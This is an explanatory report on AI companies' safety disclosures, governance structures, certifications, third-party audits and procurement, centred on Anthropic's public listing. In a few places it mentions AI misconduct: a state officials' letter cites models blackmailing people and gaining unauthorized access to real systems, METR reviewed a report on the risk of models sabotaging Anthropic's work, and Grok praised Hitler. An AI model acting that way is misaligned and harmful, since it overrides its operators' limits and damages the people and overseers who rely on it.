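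Anthropic intends to go further in this direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. So Anthropic tells investors that it has to rely more on its models and that it may become less able to check them.

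### Why extinction is hard to price

The warning about existential risk is much vaguer. Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised" about such risks, inside the company and elsewhere. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. The wording is milder than the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who Nolan notes has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

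Even investors who believe that range have little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares. The same catastrophe would wipe out every other investment and leave nobody to enjoy having chosen better, so selling Anthropic's shares to buy a supermarket's would offer no protection. A naive calculation that ignored this would cut the company's $965 billion value by between $97 billion and $241 billion.

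A smaller disaster matters more to the share price, because it could ruin Anthropic while the rest of the market survived. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders could then lose their whole investment, and victims would bear any losses the company could not pay.

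### Who could stop a release

Anthropic presents its governance to investors as a reason to believe it will act on these warnings. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The table is based on the prospectus cover and Delaware law, under which Anthropic operates.

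| Who or what | What it can force | What it cannot force |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation status | Directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit | Any particular decision, such as delaying a model |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | The election and removal of a majority of directors | The result of general shareholder votes |
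| Founders' company (Class F) | The result of general shareholder votes, with 50.1% of the voting power, and the election of the other directors | The Trust's choice of directors, if the founders act alone |
| Employees (Class E) | Votes on certain limited matters | General shareholder decisions |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Very little, with one vote per share | Anything the founders vote against |

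Class N stock, which mainly belongs to business partners, generally has no vote.

Directors of a public benefit corporation are legally protected if they put safety ahead of profit, but they are not required to. Delaware courts will generally accept how directors balance the two if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so people harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware also requires the company to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

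The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Wall Street Journal section of the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the Trust picks four of Anthropic's seven directors and can stop company decisions. It also calls the Trust opaque. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company says it looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the newest appointment days before the filing.

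The Trust could choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but its appointees were not a majority of the board before the stock market listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on LessWrong in early October, listed the directors at that time. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by common shareholders, an investor representative held another, and the Trust had filled only three of its four seats. The board could therefore split three to three, and the chief executive had the right to break ties. The post also pointed out that the agreement governing the Trust was not public, so outsiders could not read the terms on which someone might dissolve it.

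The founders' power comes from a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist. The seven co-founders control it through a limited liability company because, in the words of the draft filing that Reuters saw, they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, added that Class A shareholders may have little practical influence. Founder control protects the mission from impatient shareholders, but it also shields the founders if they change their minds about the mission, leaving the Trust as the main check on them.

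However, Mowshowitz reports that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and that the Trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. He also considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

If Anthropic's next model did badly in a safety test shortly before its planned release, Amodei could hold it back, as he did with Mythos. If he wanted to release it anyway, directors chosen by the Trust could stop him, provided the Trust had filled its seats and those directors agreed. The founders could then appeal to the employees, many of whom own shares or expect to.

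Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker recalls the episode to ask who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no". Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, Anthropic's are getting a formal vote on certain matters, but nothing guarantees that they would use it to favor caution.

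Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic would face considerable pressure not to pause. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Rolfes calculates that the $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least seven times the level Anthropic expected for mid-2026. A year-long pause might matter to such a plan, though a delay of a few weeks hardly would.

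The founders' share is poor evidence of care by the logic of costly signals, because careless founders want control too. Lichtenberg compares the structure with those of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The Trust is better evidence, because a founder who planned to ignore safety would be reluctant to let outsiders choose most of the board. But the override reduces what the founders give up, and investors have not yet seen the Trust stop something the founders wanted.

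### What OpenAI and SpaceX have told investors

OpenAI used to advise investors in its operating agreement to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warn them that it had no obligation to make a profit, because its duty to its mission came first. Investors supplied tens of billions of dollars despite these warnings.

In October 2025 OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit foundation that appoints its directors. To win the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, and OpenAI made the promise to public officials, not only to its shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines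 to watch* (2026) nevertheless called Anthropic's benefit status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. Since both companies now have that status, an investor has to compare the safety powers each company's structure provides. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing on 8 June 2026.

xAI, which SpaceX owns, initially made a different kind of argument about safety. When Elon Musk launched the company in 2023, he said that an AI curious about the universe would be on humanity's side, a claim investors have no practical way to test. xAI also began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. A company can therefore advertise a public purpose while raising its first money and later drop the legal duty to pursue it.

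Companies that don't talk about safety also face objections to founder control. Maryland Comptroller (2026) lists 13 state officials and pension managers who urged SpaceX to strengthen its governance before its listing, including Brooke Lierman of Maryland and Mark Levine of New York City, who both later pressed Anthropic. SpaceX also profits directly from Anthropic's growth. Its prospectus confirmed that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, although either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

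### How an analyst scores governance

PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes published a scorecard on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's filing was still confidential. He rated companies out of ten on governance (20% of the total), revenue quality (25%), durability of competitive advantage (20%), capital efficiency (20%) and independence in computing power (15%), but did not include a measure of model safety.

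Anthropic scored 8.0 for governance, which contributed 1.6 points to its total of 8.2. Rolfes liked that it was a single company with a legal duty to balance mission and returns, whereas OpenAI had been through a complicated restructuring. But he gave governance the widest range of possible revisions, from 5.5 to 8.5, because he did not yet know whether the founders would have special voting shares or whether the Trust would keep its status. The prospectus has since confirmed both. A governance score of 5.5 would lower the total to 7.7, and a score of 8.5 would raise it to 8.3.

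| Company | Score out of 10 | Valuation ($bn) | Annualized revenue ($bn) | Valuation per point ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks (data software) | 8.9 | 134 | 5.4 | 15.1 |
| Anthropic | 8.2 | 965 | 47 | 117.7 |
| xAI, within SpaceX | 5.0 | 250 | 3.2 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 852 | 25–33 | 177.5 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.3 | 32 | 0 | 13.9 |

The score measures quality, not size, so the last column does not support Rolfes's conclusion that the market has mispriced either Anthropic or OpenAI. A small, excellent company will always look cheap per point, as Databricks does here. Multiplying Anthropic's possible loss of half a point by $117.7 billion would also not give the price of good governance.

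His valuation scenarios run from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion and depend on profit margins and future revenue, not governance. He discusses governance mainly as something that might slow the regulator's review, limit shareholders' rights or reduce the company's flexibility. Axios likewise thought the duty to balance profit against the public good might lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook's scorecard cannot show that investors value the Trust as protection against a disaster, though they may well do so.

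### Whether the warnings are any use

Disclosing a risk factor does not commit a company to doing anything about it. Anthropic can warn that its safeguards may fail and still release its next model. The warning also gives it some protection, since a shareholder who sues after a loss will find it harder to claim ignorance of a risk the company disclosed. Critics of the listing wanted Anthropic to act on the dangers it described. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Levine asked the company to pause its plans until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Others signed the MisAnthropic Statement. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported that the statement's supporters accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation.

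Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico made more detailed requests in a letter to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reported it the day before trading began. The officials, all Democrats, wanted answers before then:

- Anthropic should explain how it will manage the existential risks it has warned of, including loss of human control, blackmail by models and unauthorized access to real systems.
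- It should set an end date for the founders' special rights and disclose more about how the Trust works. The officials pointed out that the founders would keep control even if their stake in the company fell to 10%.
- It should publish reports on how delays to its models would affect revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profit.

Lierman said the retirement savings of teachers, firefighters and police officers were at stake. New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, called the requests a bare minimum that every AI company should meet before it sells shares to the public.

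The request for reports on delays is the most practical of these. Anthropic asks investors to believe that it would give up revenue for safety, and they cannot judge this without knowing how much revenue it could afford to lose. If a three-month delay would leave it unable to pay for its computing power, its authority to pause is worth much less than the share structure suggests. Investors could also compare regular reports with what the company did when a delay became necessary.

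The warnings Anthropic did publish still deserve credit. Chakravorti wants a separate statement of the risks to the public, but he grants that the prospectus informs investors with "unusual zeal". Candour also carries legal risk, since Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Investors and insurers can also act on specific admissions. A pension fund that reads about the unauthorized access can ask to see the incident reports, and an insurer can charge more or exclude such losses from its policy.

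The general warnings are less informative, because a careless company could easily copy them. Lawyers also have reason to list every danger they can think of, since leaving one out is more likely to bring a lawsuit than adding one. An investor with limited time would learn more from sentences about things that have already happened, and about risks to the company that not all of its rivals share.

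Disclosure also depends on readers being able to decide not to buy. BNN Bloomberg's *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) reported in December that the financial leaders of five states had asked the main stock index providers to postpone adding Anthropic because of the risk to investors. Funds that track an index generally have to buy what is in it, so many people saving for retirement will own the shares regardless of what is in the prospectus.

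## What certificates and outside audits attest, and who pays for them

A prospectus is a company's own account of its risks. Business buyers usually want outside evidence too, and many will not consider a vendor without it, so AI companies obtain certificates. A certificate is a statement by an outside body that an organization or product meets a named standard. Most of these standards concern the company's security and procedures, and an auditor can complete the audit without querying the model. A buyer could easily mistake the resulting certificate for proof that the AI is safe.

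| Scheme | What it covers | How long it lasts | Does an outsider test the model's behaviour? | Who advertises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over systems and data | No expiry date, but customers want a recent one | No | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Three years, with yearly checks | No | Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 plus a questionnaire on controls | Depends on the ISO certificate | No | Companies on a public register |
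| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | One year, with new tests each quarter | Yes | ElevenLabs |

### SOC 2: who can get at the data

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data. Suppose the reseller that supplied the bank's chatbot wants a SOC 2 report. Its managers first describe the system to be audited, including which products it covers. The audit must cover security, and the managers can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. They also write the controls themselves, such as a rule that a manager must approve anyone who gets access to customer transcripts. Then they hire an accounting firm.

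For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether staff followed the controls over a period, usually three months to a year. They might pick 25 people who received access, ask for the approvals and find that two are missing. The report lists such exceptions and gives the accountants' opinion, which can be clean or qualified.

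A customer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the full audit report. Everyone else sees only a badge on the vendor's website, and the badge looks the same whether the accountants found no exceptions or a dozen. The report may not cover the model at all, because a vendor that builds on another company's model can name that company as a supplier and leave the supplier's controls out of the audit. Accountants call this a carve-out.

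Accurate processing is the subject closest to model behaviour, but even there the accountants test the vendor's controls and do not try to make the model misbehave. xAI's customers could not have learned from a SOC 2 report that its chatbot, Grok, would praise Hitler, as it did in July 2025. A bank about to hand over its customers' conversations has good reason to ask who will be able to read them, and a Type 2 report is decent evidence on that. The report is less useful for choosing between the leading developers, since nearly all of them have one.

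### ISO/IEC 42001: how the company manages its AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international management-system standard specifically for AI, meaning that it covers how an organization runs its processes. It sets no pass mark for how the organization's product behaves.

The developer again sets the scope. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, chooses controls from a list of 38, and writes a statement explaining any it leaves out. A certification company reads these documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people do what the documents describe. If they do, the developer gets a certificate for three years, with a shorter audit each year. A national accreditation body supervises the certification company, a protection many newer schemes lack.

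The developer has to test its AI systems, but it decides which results are good enough. Suppose its tests show that one attack in twenty gets customer data out of a model. The developer could still be certified if it had recorded the risk, considered what to do about it, and had a responsible manager accept the remaining risk. A developer would fail if it had no list of its AI systems, nobody in charge of them, and no way for staff to report a problem.

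Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under a headline that called it certification "for responsible AI". Schellman, the certification company, had attested only that Anthropic's management system met the standard. A developer with an orderly process could still decide to release a dangerous model.

In October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI, a scheme based partly on this certificate, together with a catalogue of 243 controls. At Level 1 a company answers a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. At Level 2 it adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an AI system scores the questionnaire. The public register is an advantage over SOC 2, because anyone can read a company's claims and compare them with a rival's. But neither level involves testing the model by attacking it, and a well-written answer can score well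 even if it is false.

### AIUC-1: tests with insurance attached

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI agents and created AIUC-1 to decide which agents are fit to insure. Rune Kvist, a co-founder who used to work at Anthropic, compared its role to crash testing. He told Fortune (2025) that Toyota does not run the crash tests for its own cars and that AI needs independent testers too.

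The comparison is a good one, but AIUC-1 is weaker in one respect, because vendors have more control over their assessment than carmakers have over crash tests. The crash-test institute that US car insurers fund normally buys its cars from dealers, and a carmaker cannot choose a more lenient laboratory. A vendor applies for AIUC-1. According to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, it chooses its auditor and has discretion over which tools, data flows and deployment setting the assessment covers. The auditor then collects evidence about the vendor's policies and controls and writes the report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises this part of the work as the Operational Controls Audit. AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

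Those tests set AIUC-1 apart from the other three schemes. On Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman described thousands of simulated attacks on each agent. They argued that the testing can't become a formality because an agent either passes or fails. That is partly true, but somebody still has to choose the attacks and decide how many can succeed before the agent fails. A buyer needs to know both to understand what passing means.

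Vendors already use the certificate in their sales material. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the customer-service agent seller Fin, recommends it to buyers as a structured way to assess whether a vendor has tested for risks such as data leaks. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, told customers that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements. One agent that answers questions about property got its certificate in four weeks, after extra tests and some strengthening with help from ElevenLabs engineers. The strengthening is encouraging because it suggests that the process led to real changes, but four weeks could also mean that the standard is easy to meet. The share of applicants who fail would settle the question, since a certificate's value depends on how many careless vendors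 can pass.

Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. In AIUC's defense, Dattani and his fellow guest said that a tester who also insures the product has "skin in the game", because careless certification leads to insurance claims.

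The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a certifier earns $30,000 from certifying and insuring a careless agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million insured loss during the year (all figures are invented). The expected loss is $50,000, so a certifier that bore the whole loss would turn the agent away. If other insurers bore 90% of it, the certifier's own expected loss would be only $5,000, and it could expect to make money by certifying the agent. AIUC's insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London market, so its incentive depends heavily on its own share of the losses. The insurers behind it would presumably demand tougher tests after a few years of heavy losses, but that correction is slow and works only for harm that leads to a claim. An insurer has no financial reason to look for a fault that nobody will notice or that the policy excludes.

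### When the audited company pays

The vendor pays for the assessment in all four schemes, including AIUC's, which has an unusual structure, and it normally picks the auditor. An auditor who writes an unwelcome report may lose the client next year, and other clients may hear about it. To guard against the temptation to soften a report, accountants need a licence, must follow rules on independence, and have their work reviewed periodically by other accountants. Even so, Zeltser writes that firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

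In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through such audits quickly, of supplying customers with invented evidence and with audit conclusions that it had written in advance. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors issue the reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor or use one from its network. Whether or not the accusations are true, an auditor in a software company's network depends on that company for new clients, which creates a second conflict of interest on top of the usual one.

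An auditor's conflict of interest is worse when it depends on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from such clients. Frontier AI has very few developers, so a specialist auditor could hardly avoid this dependence. Losing one of six clients would severely damage a small firm, so it has more reason to avoid annoying them than an accountant with 500 SOC 2 clients does.

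The best evidence on how much the payer matters comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to get a pollution audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

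- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold it.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, the audits were nearly useless for judging whether a plant complied. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Even if every plant that complied got a clean report, only 41 of every 93 clean reports, or 44%, would have been correct. Based on the overall rate alone, a plant had a 41% chance of complying.

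Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less once they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Pollution fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also relied on repeatable measurements, which AI auditors mostly lack. Two competent people who measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings, but competent teams attacking the same AI model may find quite different weaknesses. A gap between their reports would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than a gap between chimney readings.

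Lenient certifiers can also attract untrustworthy customers. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared sites with and without the seal in a sample of more than 500,000. As an independent measure of trustworthiness, he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its automated tests downloaded software from the sites and gave each one a new email address to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

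Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, because sites with a seal tend to be shops and services, which have more opportunities to misbehave than personal pages do. A significant difference remained. The likely reason is that honest sites with a good name had little need of a seal, while dubious ones had a lot to gain and could get it without much scrutiny. A buyer who relied on the seal would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it, although about 95% of the sites that carried it were fine.

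Stricter schemes can avoid this. The Better Business Bureau asked more of applicants than TRUSTe did, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

A similar study of AI certificates would compare the incident records of certified and uncertified products of the same type. Certifiers could make it possible by publishing the names of all applicants, including those who failed.

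### Four levels of assurance

These certificates do not settle the doubts about frontier developers, whose own tests are the main evidence that their models are safe. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits of these companies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) described its purpose as ending a system in which developers grade their own homework. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the nonprofit plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor.

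AVERI has interests of its own. The Decoder reported that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who want more accountability. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists AIUC among the donors. In their audit proposal, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing models would help insurers price policies for businesses that use those models, which is AIUC's market. The argument may well be right, but it could also benefit a donor's business.

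The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit:

| Level | Time | What auditors can do | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a system with its filters on or off, and read some internal documents | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat some of the developer's own tests, examine logs and past incidents, and interview staff | Expected by mid-2026 |
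| 3, high | Several years | Study the inner workings of all models and pursue any concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Check the whole company for deliberate deception | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues consider Level 1 the highest level reached in current practice. They say one of the first examples came when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. They want every frontier developer to reach Level 1, and the most advanced ones to reach Level 2 soon.

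The step from Level 1 to Level 2 would matter most to the bank with the chatbot, which could not check the developer's statements about its tests. At Level 2, auditors compute a statistical fingerprint of the model they examined and compare it with the fingerprint of the model customers get. They rerun a sample of the tests to check whether the developer did them as described. They also compare the official procedure for approving a release with what staff say happened, which no certificate for a chatbot vendor would reveal.

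The proposal would also require auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of a developer's public chatbot can still mislead readers, because staff may be using a stronger model with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may also behave differently when connected to tools. And a developer with a secure public product may poorly protect the files that contain the model, which a thief could run without any of the safeguards. SOC 2 and AIUC-1 allow all these gaps because they let the vendor choose the scope.

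Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Higher levels are meant to fix this by giving auditors deeper access, but that protects only against a developer that deceives its auditor. In Gujarat, the auditors themselves produced the false figures, though they could visit the plants and take whatever readings they needed. An auditor with complete access to a developer's records could still write a lenient report to keep the contract.

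The proposal has separate remedies for that. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. A new body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the US has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but for now developers would still pay them.

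Governments could do the audits instead. The UK and US institutes that test models before release have found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision. They think governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology, and they do not want a single institution to control all AI oversight. The Gujarat scheme fits that preference because its auditors were also private firms.

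Under the proposal, the public would get a summary or redacted version of the audit report, while the board, the executives and sometimes regulators would get the full text. Before publication, developers could correct factual errors in the report and fix faults the auditors had found. A clean report might therefore mean that the auditors found no faults, or that they found serious ones that the company then fixed. Customers would benefit either way, but they could judge how careful the developer had been before the audit only if the report listed the repairs.

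### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of this kind. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that SB 315 passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026. The bill became law in July and applies to large frontier developers, meaning those with at least $500 million in annual revenue and models above a certain size. They must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. California and New York have comparable laws on AI safety, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

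The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the government contractor Carahsoft. The ban on financial interests presumably covers owning shares. It cannot cover the audit fee, because then nobody could do the work, so the auditor still has a financial reason to want to be hired again the next year.

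The law's best feature is the access it gives auditors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that developers must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents they published with redactions. An auditor could therefore read the redacted passages and check whether the developer had good reason to hide them.

It is less clear what the auditor does with this access, and law firms describe the task differently. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the audit covers the part of the law on frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a check on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements generally. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions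 an examination of model risks and mitigations, which would be more demanding than either.

If DLA Piper's reading is right, the audit will share a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001. The law prescribes what a framework must address, but the developer writes the framework, so a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. That would give companies a reason to promise less. The auditor must make recommendations as well as report on compliance, so a good auditor could still point out that a framework was too weak.

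The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results. This is a clear improvement for outsiders over SOC 2, where a customer must sign an agreement to see anything beyond a badge.

Skadden notes that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors are still writing theirs. The trade association CCIA objected that no credible set of independent auditors exists yet. Its members include Google and Meta, which have an obvious interest in delay, but Brundage and colleagues likewise wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist. They concluded that the field should grow quickly, whereas CCIA used the shortage to argue against the timetable.

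### The White House accord

Six companies face a much earlier deadline. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company must control and monitor its models, and an internal team must make sure the controls work. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" must also assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

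The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Under that timetable, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

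Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor who starts early could help a company write better standards, but might then have to judge its own advice. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the commitments carry no clear penalties, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls will cover, and that the audit has no completion date. A company that hires an auditor by December 31 would therefore meet the deadline even if the first report arrived in 2028.

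| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant and its emissions | The regulator received the reports |
| AVERI's proposal, Level 2 | The developer, on standard terms | The developer, until someone finds a better way | Key systems, logs, incidents and staff | A summary or redacted report |
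| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Not specified | No duty to publish |

The signatories state that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Customers will have little basis for that confidence unless companies choose to publish the audit findings, because the auditor reports to the company's own board. In January, customers can still ask a vendor which firm it hired, what that firm may examine, and whether the firm may publish a finding that the vendor dislikes. A refusal to answer would suggest that the auditor is not strict, since a company with a strict auditor has good reason to advertise it.

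The accord also offers a low-cost way to copy Gujarat's approach. Faisal reports that the companies will now deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The six companies could pay their audit fees into a common fund there and have auditors assigned at random. But AI developers finance the Forum, so someone else would have to decide which audit firms were eligible.

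## How companies choose an AI vendor and what the contract promises

Vendors collect certificates and audit reports partly because several people at a customer's company have to approve a purchase. One team wants the product, security staff check the vendor, a purchasing department compares offers, and lawyers read the contract. None of them is necessarily responsible for judging whether the model behaves safely.

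| Step | Who judges | Usual evidence | How safety enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The team that wants the product, and IT | Analysts' reports, reputation, existing suppliers | As a general impression of the vendor |
| Security questionnaire | Security staff | The vendor's answers, SOC 2 reports | Mostly as data protection |
| Pilot | Future users | Results on the company's own tasks | Only if someone tests for bad behaviour |
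| Scoring | A purchasing committee | The earlier results, turned into points | As far as the weights allow |
| Legal review | Lawyers | The draft contract | As a question of who pays for harm |

The order varies, and a small firm may skip most of these steps by accepting a developer's terms online.

### From shortlist to pilot

To replace the chatbot that misquoted a fee, the bank's IT staff might list perhaps five vendors, drawing on firms they already buy from and on reports by technology analysts such as Gartner. Gartner's *AI Solution Report* (Valdes, Batchu and Driver, 2025) advised heads of IT to see Anthropic as a top-tier provider, "especially when AI safety is prioritized". The public summary cites no tests or incident rates to support this, and only paying clients can read the full report. Gartner states that no third party influences its research, though it sells services to both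 technology vendors and buyers. If the bank relies on the summary, Anthropic's safety reputation may shape the shortlist before the bank's staff have examined a model.

Other analysts leave safety out of their advice. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long contracts, consider several models and watch prices. Using several models protects the bank from price rises, but each one needs its own safety tests. Forrester also expects that Anthropic may buy other software firms after its listing, which would put Claude in products companies already use. The bank would then get a new model through a software update, without comparing vendors first.

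Shortlisted vendors receive a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions. US universities share a publicly available one called HECVAT. Its 2025 version includes questions about AI, such as whether the university can switch the AI features off, whether what users type influences the model, and whether the vendor logs who used the AI and what they did. Most of these questions call for a yes or no about whether a control exists, so a vendor can do well without reporting how often its model misbehaves.

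AI developers prepare for customers' vendor reviews. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, for example, offers SOC 2 Type II reports and other documents for security, legal and procurement teams. This saves everyone time, but reviewers start with the evidence the vendor chose to assemble.

Another HECVAT question is whether the vendor has had a SOC 2 audit, which favours established vendors that can send every customer the same report. A Type 2 report needs months of records, so a start-up that hears about a tender six weeks before the deadline cannot get one in time, however good its controls are. The bank could treat newcomers more fairly by accepting a Type 1 report now and a firm date for the Type 2.

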